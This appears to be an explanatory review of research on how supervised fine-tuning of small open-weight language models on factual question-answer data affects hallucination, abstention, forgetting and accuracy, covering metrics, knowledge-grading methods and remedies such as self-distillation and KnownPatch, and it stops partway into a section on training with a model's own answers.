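# Supervised fine-tuning on factual questions: effects on hallucination, abstention and accuracy in small open-weight language models

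## What is measured, and what does fine-tuning change?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on examples that pair an input with a target answer. The model learns to reproduce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and others use it to adapt small open-weight models. Small models have up to about 14 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and train further. Well-known families include Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, Gemma from Google and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

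Small language models get many factual questions wrong. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put 1,000 short factual questions to twelve models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and told them never to abstain. Their accuracy ranged from 35% to 61%. One remedy that takes little compute is to fine-tune on factual questions and answers. Depending on the answers in the training data, the fine-tuned model may give fewer false answers, give more of them, or decline questions it could have answered.

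A hallucination usually means a false answer given as if it were true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with its input. Under this definition, a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but is not hallucinating.

### Answering from memory and from a passage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights to make a very large body of text as probable as possible. Factual associations form in the weights as a by-product, and there is no separate list of facts. For example, "Paris" becomes a very likely next token after "The capital of France is".

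Models learn facts well in pre-training when the text repeats them often, and badly otherwise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound for errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn: after pre-training, the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The bound assumes a stylised setting and a model whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data. It fits the familiar observation that models rarely miss the capital of a country and often invent the birthday of an obscure person. The invented birthday still looks like a date because the model has learned the form of the answer much better than the content.

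A model at this stage is called a base model. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has further trained to follow instructions.

A model can answer a question from memory or copy the answer from a passage in its input. A closed-book question comes without a passage, and an open-book question comes with one or more. A supporting passage contains the answer, while a distractor passage looks relevant but doesn't contain it. Open-book questions allow a further kind of error, in which the model's answer contradicts the passage.

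### The loss

SFT keeps the arithmetic of pre-training but applies it to the target answer. For an input x and a target made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, training lowers the loss

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the target. If the model already gives the full answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives the answer a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and training has far more to gain by raising it.

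The formula contains only the target and its probability, not whether the answer is true or whether the model could have produced it before training. Fine-tuning therefore trains a model to make the target string more likely whether or not its weights already encode the fact. This is the source of the worry that unfamiliar facts in the training data teach a model to produce answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* and largely confirmed it.

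Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA uses less memory because it leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. Both methods minimize the same loss function.

The same fact can enter the training data in three ways. The question below comes from Gekhman and colleagues' data, and the passage is an illustration.

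| Kind of pair | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
| Open-book | Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District, in the south of Belize. What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
| "I don't know" | What is the capital of Toledo District? | I don't know |

Training on the closed-book pair rewards recall if the model has already learned the fact, and guessing if it hasn't. With the open-book pair, the model can lower the loss just by copying the answer from the passage. A distractor passage for the same question might be about Belmopan, the national capital of Belize and one of the wrong answers that Gekhman and colleagues' model gave.

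In the third pair, the loss treats "I don't know" like any other string. A single example doesn't link the phrase to ignorance, so any link has to come from which questions have it as their target. Refusal-aware tuning applies this idea by using "I don't know" as the target for questions the model cannot answer.

### Correct, wrong, declined

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer. Declining for lack of knowledge is also called abstention. C, W and D are the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and declined questions, and n is their total.

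To judge refusals, we also need to know what the model could answer before training. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, split the test questions into those the original model answered correctly (known) and those it answered wrongly (unknown), then count what the trained model does with each group. Refusing a known question is over-refusal. Answering an unknown question wrongly is over-answering, since the model should have declined. Answering a known question wrongly after training is factual forgetting.

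Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before training, 400 correctly and 600 wrongly. After training, it answers 250 correctly and 150 wrongly, and declines the other 600. It had answered 150 of those 600 correctly before training. For simplicity, assume that the model has neither learned nor forgotten any facts, so the 250 questions it now answers correctly are ones it also answered correctly before.

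| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / n | 40% | 25% |
| Coverage | (C + W) / n | 100% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | W / (C + W) | 60% | 37.5% |
| Wrong-answer rate | W / n | 60% | 15% |
| Over-refusal | known questions declined / all known questions | 0% | 37.5% |
| Precision of refusals | unknown questions declined / D | none declined | 75% |
| Recall of refusals | unknown questions declined / all unknown questions | 0% | 75% |

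(That 37.5% and 75% each appear twice is an accident of the numbers.)

The fine-tuned model is wrong far less often, and the answers it does give are more likely to be correct, but it also declines 150 questions it could have answered correctly. A model that declined 600 questions at random would be left with 160 correct and 240 wrong answers. Its wrong-answer rate would fall from 60% to 24%, but its hallucination rate would stay at 60%. A lower wrong-answer rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned which questions to decline, because even random refusals lower it. A lower hallucination rate means that the model declined questions it would have got wrong more often than chance would predict, at least if its answers themselves have not changed.

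Some scores also give credit for proper refusals, and this report calls them measures of overall quality. The simplest counts a reply as good if it is correct or if it declines an unknown question. By that measure, the example model rises from 40% to 70%, while its accuracy on the same replies falls by 15 points.

### The same name over different denominators

Researchers do not agree on which questions to include in the denominator of a hallucination rate, and the choice can change how large an improvement appears. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on the same test. The older, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. OpenAI calls the share of all questions answered wrongly the hallucination rate, and it falls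 by about two thirds, from 75% to 26%. As a share of answered questions only, wrong answers fall by less than a third, from 76% to 54%.

Bang and colleagues do divide by answered questions, while taking refusals and correct answers as shares of all questions. Their results for three small instruct models show how far the measures can part:

| Model | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer rate (computed from the others) |
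|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 8.7% | 48.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 12.7% | 85.2% | 73.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9% | 18.5% | 76.0% | 58.6% |

Llama and Qwen are four points apart in accuracy, but Qwen gives about nine times as many false answers as Llama, which mostly refuses to answer. This is how the models behave as their developers released them, so anyone who fine-tunes both on the same data starts from very different baseline behavior.

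"Accuracy" is just as ambiguous. Gekhman and colleagues report 61.8% for a model trained partly on "I don't know" targets, against 43.0% for one trained on the same questions with the real answers throughout. But the first figure covers only the 58.7% of questions that the model answered. Its accuracy over all questions was about 36%, lower than the other model's. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several such scores, including an F-score that averages accuracy over all questions with accuracy over answered ones. In the worked example, this F-score falls from 40% to 35.7%, so by that measure the training made the model slightly worse.

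The measured rate of over-refusal depends on how researchers decide whether the model could have answered. Bang and colleagues count every refusal as false, because they draw their questions from Wikipedia pages and assume that the models were trained on them. This assumption is generous when an 8-billion-parameter model is asked about an obscure page. An and Xu use the original model's answers to decide. Pan and colleagues ask the same model the declined questions again, with a prompt that forbids refusal, and count how many it answers correctly. The 83% in the table is therefore not comparable with the 37.5% in the worked example.

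Researchers then have to classify the replies. Exact string matching can reject answers that aren't wrong. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that had failed it and found that 90 were wrong, while the other ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. Many researchers now use another language model to grade replies. When Moon checked 240 replies against labels, a grader of this kind agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a string-matching rule.

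An answer's tone is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% against 11.1%), but 75.3% of wrong answers still had no hedge.

### Deciding what a model knows

Much of the research on SFT depends on whether a training fact is known to the model, meaning that the model reliably recalls it before fine-tuning. A single answer is not enough to establish this, because the answer can change with the wording of the prompt. It can also change by chance if the model samples from likely tokens instead of using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

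Gekhman and colleagues deal with this by asking many times. Their method, SliCK, uses few-shot prompts, which place several solved questions ahead of the new one so that even a base model will continue the pattern with an answer. Each question gets ten different prompts with four solved examples each, all of the same type as the question. For every prompt they take one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per fact. The fact then receives one of four grades:

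| Grade | Condition | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
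| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

These shares are specific to PaLM 2-S, a Google model whose weights are not public. The same questions would split differently for another model, so the grading has to be redone for each one. Grading the full dataset took more than 15 million answers.

The Unknown grade is quite reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so few of those facts were known after all. That figure rose when facts were graded with fewer than ten prompts, which suggests that a quick check mislabels some known facts as unknown. The "Known" label is less reliable. Gekhman and colleagues apply it to the first three grades, and a fact qualifies with one correct answer in 160 samples. For a question with few plausible answers, such as a person's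 occupation, that answer could be luck. WeaklyKnown facts are poor examples of knowledge in the ordinary sense, and a study that uses a different threshold may classify them as unknown.

### The usual tests

Five kinds of test recur in this research.

- TriviaQA is a large collection of general-knowledge quiz questions.
- PopQA asks about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure, so that researchers can see how errors grow as popularity falls.
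- EntityQuestions, the source of the examples above, turns entries of the database Wikidata into simple questions about birthplaces, founders, capitals and the like.
- SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, hard even for the largest models of its time, with the grades correct, incorrect and not attempted.
- Long-form claim checking splits a longer text into separate claims and tests each one against a reference; in the version of Bang and colleagues, 45% of the claims from Llama-3.1-8B held up.

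### Grading that rewards guessing

Most published tests report accuracy, which gives a refusal zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why hallucinations survive later training. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. They imagine a Model A that signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a Model B that scores higher only because it guesses whenever A would abstain. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

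To discourage guessing, a benchmark can deduct k points for a wrong answer, as school exams have long done. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − k(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if p is greater than k/(k + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up passages before answering, uses a penalty of 4, so its threshold is 80%.

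If k is the penalty for a wrong answer, the model in the worked example scores 0.40 − 0.60k before fine-tuning and 0.25 − 0.15k after it. Fine-tuning therefore lowers the score when k is below 1/3 and raises it when k is above 1/3. At a penalty of 4, the model scores −2.00 before fine-tuning and −0.35 after it, both worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question. The fine-tuned model is right on 62.5% of the questions it answers, but it would need to be right on 80% to break even at that penalty.

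A later experiment shows how measuring only accuracy gives developers an incentive to reject a method that works. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four large commercial models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Under a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, all four improved, with Gemini rising from 0.43 to 0.52.

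The 2026 version of the proposal also puts the test's scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Small models may not adjust, however. When Moon raised the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90%, the twelve models did not abstain more.

The argument's arithmetic is correct. Its causal claim, that benchmark scoring makes hallucination persist, is harder to establish, because neither the count of benchmarks nor the experiment tracks a model through development. SFT also lowers the loss on the targets in its training data rather than maximising a test score, so grading influences it only through the people who choose the data and decide when to stop training. Gekhman and colleagues, for instance, define their early stopping point as the pass through the data with the highest accuracy on a development set. If used to choose between the two models in the worked example,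 this rule would select the one that gets 600 questions wrong.

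## What happens when training answers contain facts the model does not know?

When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on facts it didn't know, the model learned them and also started giving wrong answers to other questions, both mostly late in training.

The training sets were equal in size and drew on 12 kinds of facts from EntityQuestions, with the share of Unknown facts ranging from none to all. The test questions covered other facts of the same kinds. Their answers were not in the training data, so a change in test accuracy had to come mainly from how well the model used what it already knew.

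The model learned Unknown facts far more slowly than Known ones. Its accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. By then it had learned most of the Known facts but few of the Unknown ones, and it did about as well as a model trained without the Unknown ones. But after 50 epochs the model reproduced every training answer, and its test accuracy was lower the more Unknown facts the data contained. The accuracy of a model trained only on Unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs, while models trained only on HighlyKnown or only on MaybeKnown facts lost half a point or less. The Unknown-only model also lost facts it had known well, with accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions falling from 95.6% to 55.8%.

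A linear formula fits the accuracies that Gekhman and colleagues recorded after each epoch:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned / all training facts)

Suppose half of the training facts are Known and half are Unknown. The formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the Known half, and 36.4% once it has learned both. The harm depends on how many Unknown facts the model has learned so far, not on how many the data contain, so stopping early helps.

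Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of questions that the training data did not include. For example, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could lead to more errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues saw this as a sign that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support, but they tested only this one model.

### Forgetting in Qwen and Llama models

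Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They use "hallucination" only for factual forgetting, meaning errors on questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so wrong guesses about facts it never knew don't count.

They sorted facts with SliCK, kept only the two extreme categories, and trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Each fact gave the country a place is in, the capital of a country or region, or the language or country of origin of a creative work. To measure forgetting, they held back other HighlyKnown facts and tested the model on them throughout training.

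The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the question format within one or two epochs and then answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78% as it learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. In a control run with only the known facts, accuracy held steady and ended at 95.8%, so the new facts, not fine-tuning itself, caused the loss. The larger Qwen model and the Llama model ended at 85–86%, compared with 95–97% in their control runs.

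Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the smallest model and by 18 to 19 points in the two larger ones. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. The smallest model answered only about 15–17% of them correctly before training. Training on the mixed data left that figure at about 14%, while training on known facts alone cut it to 4–5%. Leaving out new facts therefore also lowered accuracy, although on facts that the model could rarely produce anyway.

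### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the forgetting:

- **Habit.** Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Any set of unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- **Capacity.** The model has limited room, and new facts push out old ones. Damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of all kinds.
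- **Interference.** The model represents similar names in similar ways, so a change to one also affects the others. Damage should depend on how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in, and the number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million. The model learned all of them in every run.

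Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak with a million place-like names, but by no more than 4 points with identifiers at any scale. It made little difference whether the invented places belonged to real countries, invented countries or random codes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could therefore store a million new facts, which is strong evidence that a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

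Kaplan and colleagues then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each place-like name with pieces of identifiers. They measured similarity to real cities in the model before any fine-tuning, as the cosine of the angle between internal vectors (1 means the same direction). These are the results for 10,000 invented places:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
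|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Place-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Place-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The steady increase favours the interference explanation. It is weaker evidence against the habit explanation, because a model that has learned to give baseless answers about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might not do the same for Milan. The test also measured only whether the model still got well-known facts right, not whether it had become more willing to guess about things it had never known.

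An older experiment suggests that training answers can change this willingness too. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model learned from answers written either by a model of its own size or by one with 13 billion parameters. After one epoch, it gave these replies to 17,524 test questions:

| Source of training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Hallucination rate |
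|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 7,205 | 675 | 9,644 | 8.6% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 8,390 | 1,168 | 7,966 | 12.2% |

Training on the larger model's answers made the small model decline 1,678 fewer questions, giving 1,185 more correct answers and 493 more wrong ones. Larger models know more, so their answers are more likely to contain facts the small model lacks. This is one reason to rewrite training answers to fit the model being trained. But the larger model probably also wrote "I don't know" less often, and that alone could have taught the small model to decline less.

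### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity by treating the model's store of facts as a single matrix, W. Each subject x has a key k_x, the vector that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer y has an output vector u_y. The score of answer y for subject x is

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Now let the model train on the invented fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes W by roughly

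ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. But Milan's answer comes from the same matrix, so the step also changes the score of each answer y for Milan, by

η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, learning about Bergadena also pushes Milan towards Greece. If Bergadena were a random identifier with an unrelated key, the push would be close to zero.

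These pushes add up over many new facts. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once another country's score exceeds Italy's. Facts whose correct answers start with a smaller lead should therefore be forgotten sooner, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts.

The theory also predicts that the risk to an old fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. This ranks the four kinds of names correctly, but gives the wrong amounts when measured similarity is used as the overlap. A million identifiers would then have about 40 times the total squared overlap of 10,000 place-like names (1,000,000 × 0.45² against 10,000 × 0.71²), yet the loss was about 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the place-like names. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and measured similarity is at best a rough guide to the overlap in the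 theory.

### Two ways to prevent the forgetting

Sometimes fine-tuning is meant only to teach a format or style, and the new facts in the data are incidental. For these cases, Kaplan and colleagues propose freezing part of the model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and which earlier research links to storing facts. With the feed-forward parts frozen, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still learned the format and answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. It learned only 1% of the new facts and forgot very little.

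This recipe may need changes for other models. Kaplan and colleagues report in an appendix that training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and that they had to train just one of the attention weight matrices. In the smaller model, training all the attention weights worked as well as training any one matrix.

When the new facts are wanted, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to an earlier version of itself:

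1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions.

The loss in the third step is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_distill(θ)

L_task is the usual loss on the target answers. The penalty is an average over token positions j:

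L_distill(θ) = averageⱼ τ² KL( softmax(zⱼ^teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(zⱼ / τ) )

Here zⱼ is the model's raw scores for every possible next token, which softmax turns into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and the temperature τ to 0.5. This temperature puts more weight on the most likely tokens.

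On a new fact the two terms conflict, because the teacher doesn't produce the correct answer, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ at 0.5 or below, the model learned new facts quickly but forgot more old ones. At 1.5 it forgot less but needed many more epochs to learn the new facts.

The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
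|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting tried | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting and reduced new learning by about one point. In the larger Qwen model and in Llama, it removed about 80% of the forgetting. LoRA protected old facts only a little, which matters in practice because many people choose it for small models. Three other methods that restrict how far the weights can move did no better, ending between 80% and 83%.

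Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a limit on the weights restricts all changes, including harmless ones, while self-distillation restricts changes in the model's answers, where interference causes harm. A further test with 10,000 place-like names supports this. When they applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, forgetting stayed at about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10 points, the same as with no penalty.

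Both remedies also helped when Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on more ordinary data: 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies in which facts appear only incidentally. They tested the model on 229 questions about facts it had known firmly. To measure the quality of its replies, they had a larger Llama model compare 200 of them with reference replies.

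| Training on Alpaca | Known facts answered correctly | Replies preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| All weights | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention parts only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

These results point in the same direction as the controlled experiment, but the differences are small. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave about six fewer correct answers than before training. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a larger loss of 7.4 points, but they measure it from a peak in the middle of training. Reply-quality scores vary by one or two points between runs, so the advantage of self-distillation over ordinary fine-tuning in the last column could be due to chance.

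### Weaker attention to the name

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to attention. When a model produces a token, attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. In the question "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", only the name determines which major is correct. If the name gets less weight, more goes to the other words, which are the same whichever person the question is about.

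Dang and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They included biographies of 2,000 of them in further pre-training of Qwen2.5-1.5B so that the model would know these people. They used questions about half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning and questions about the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model. They fine-tuned one model only on questions about known people. For each of four others, they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people.

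| Attribute | Test accuracy, all training facts known | Test accuracy, this attribute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy more than halved on the affected attribute and changed little on the other three. On real questions from EntityQuestions, it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The same replacement reduced accuracy on the affected attribute by about 50% in Llama-3.2-1B and by more in two larger models, about 81% in Qwen3-8B and about 74% in Qwen2.5-32B.

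These losses are a reason not to rely on early stopping. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about half of its accuracy on the affected attribute after one epoch, and even after three epochs it had learned only about half of the unknown training facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, such a short run did little harm. The mix of facts may explain part of the difference. When Dang and colleagues kept some known examples of an attribute in the data, accuracy fell slowly until unknown examples dominated, but without the known examples, even a few unknown ones caused a steep fall. Training on invented biographies may also have left shallower knowledge than ordinary pre-training does. With real facts from EntityQuestions, the loss was smaller but still large, at 37% of the model's accuracy on the affected kind of fact.

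The weight on the person's name fell along with accuracy. To test whether one drop caused the other, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before fine-tuning. The penalty reduced the damage on both the affected attribute and the real questions, but on the real questions the weight on the name fell even further than without it. Weaker attention to names therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The penalty may have helped partly because it restrained the model generally, much as self-distillation does.

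The errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested them on reworded questions about known people. Accuracy fell by 17–19% when most of the words stayed the same, even if the meaning changed (from "odd" to "even", for example). It fell by only 6–7% when the wording was very different, even if the meaning was the same.

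This is hard to reconcile fully with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training on identifiers did little harm, even though the questions about them used the same wording as the questions about real places. Known facts in the same training data may have protected the model in that experiment. No single experiment has yet tested both accounts, because Kaplan and colleagues did not measure attention to the names and Dang and colleagues did not vary how similar the names were to each other.

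Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, trains on unknown facts first and known facts last, with the known facts making up 20% of the data. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and much more accurate than one given the same data in random order. Even a 5% share of known facts helped. The method also worked for an attribute that the known examples at the end did not cover, so it does more than reinforce particular kinds of facts.

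### A Gemma model that lost half its accuracy

In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B on 17,726 questions and answers about rivers in the United States. The model's accuracy on such questions fell from 16.7% to 8.5%, and a version trained to abstain scored 8.6%. They suggest that forgetting caused the drop, citing Gekhman and colleagues.

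That explanation is doubtful because the Gemma model seems hardly to have learned the new facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov trained it on the whole dataset and tested it on the same questions, yet it got only 8.5% of them right. Kaplan and colleagues' models, by contrast, forgot old facts while getting more than 90% of the new ones right.

LoRA by itself is unlikely to be the reason. Kaplan and colleagues used matrices of the same size (rank 16), and their much smaller Qwen model learned about 95% of its 8,000 new facts. The training run may have been poorly tuned, or the grading may not have accepted the form of the model's answers, since the questions cover measurements such as lengths and discharge rates. Some target answers may also have been wrong, because a language model had filled in about 15% of the attributes in the underlying database.

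Accuracy may not have fallen. The original model answered 1,310 of 7,839 questions correctly, and the fine-tuned one answered 1,499 of 17,725. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on those 7,839 questions could be anywhere from 0% to 19.1%, depending on how many of its correct answers were in that set. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both models and more than one training run. The result shows that factual fine-tuning can fail badly, but gives little evidence about the cause.

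### Models specialised in science

Developers also fine-tune general models on scientific texts and tasks, which probably contain many facts the models don't know. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such fine-tuned models with the general models they came from. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific and scholarly concepts, without access to any source, and then listed references for it. Software checked each claim in the paragraphs against a survey article on the concept and looked up the references in a publication database.

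Five of the pairs have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| General model → scientific model | Scientific training | Support for claims | Valid references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | Further pre-training and SFT | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | Further pre-training and SFT | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
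| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | Further pre-training and SFT | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | SFT | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | SFT | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |

References got worse in every pair, although SciTulu scored very low partly because it tended to copy the two example references from the prompt. Support for claims fell by 0.05 to 0.07 in the three Qwen pairs and by only 0.02 in the Llama pair, and it rose slightly in the Tulu pair. Only the Qwen pairs also involved further pre-training on scientific texts, so their larger losses may come from that pre-training, from something about Qwen or from both, and are poor evidence about SFT alone. In a second check, which used web search instead of survey articles, OpenScholar scored higher than its Llama original (0.629 against 0.604).

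The automatic checks are also weak. When people judged a sample of the claims, their verdicts agreed with the survey-article check barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The web-search check agreed with them better, with a kappa of 0.27, but the people had used the same search results as their main reference. The survey-article score also penalises short answers, and the SciLitLLM models wrote shorter paragraphs than their originals. S1-Base-8B wrote slightly longer ones, so length cannot explain its drop in score.

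Abu Ahmad and colleagues also found that the scientific models as a group gave their own words lower probabilities but phrased their claims more firmly. The median certainty of phrasing was 4.87 against 4.84 on a six-point scale, a difference that is statistically significant across tens of thousands of paragraphs but too small for a reader to notice.

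## Does it help to train only on facts the model already knows?

Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts in the training data can make a model forget old ones. Leaving out the new facts usually helps, but the resulting model tends to make fewer correct claims as well as fewer false ones. Many of the gains from the method with the largest gains come from the model declining to answer.

For short questions, the simplest method is to drop every question-answer pair the model cannot already answer. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with 10,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia. Compared with training on all the pairs, dropping those pairs raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 64.1% to 65.4% on TriviaQA and from 32.3% to 35.8% on PopQA. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models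 and four tests, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Dropping whole examples is less suitable for long answers, because one answer may contain a dozen claims of which the model knows ten. To match such answers more closely to the model's knowledge, researchers can use the model's own output as the target, or estimate which claims in an existing answer the model knows and remove the rest. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches under the name knowledge-aligned SFT.

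### The model's own answers as targets

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once with retrieved passages in its input and once without. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies, leaving out the passages, and had both copies write about 183 other people without retrieved passages.

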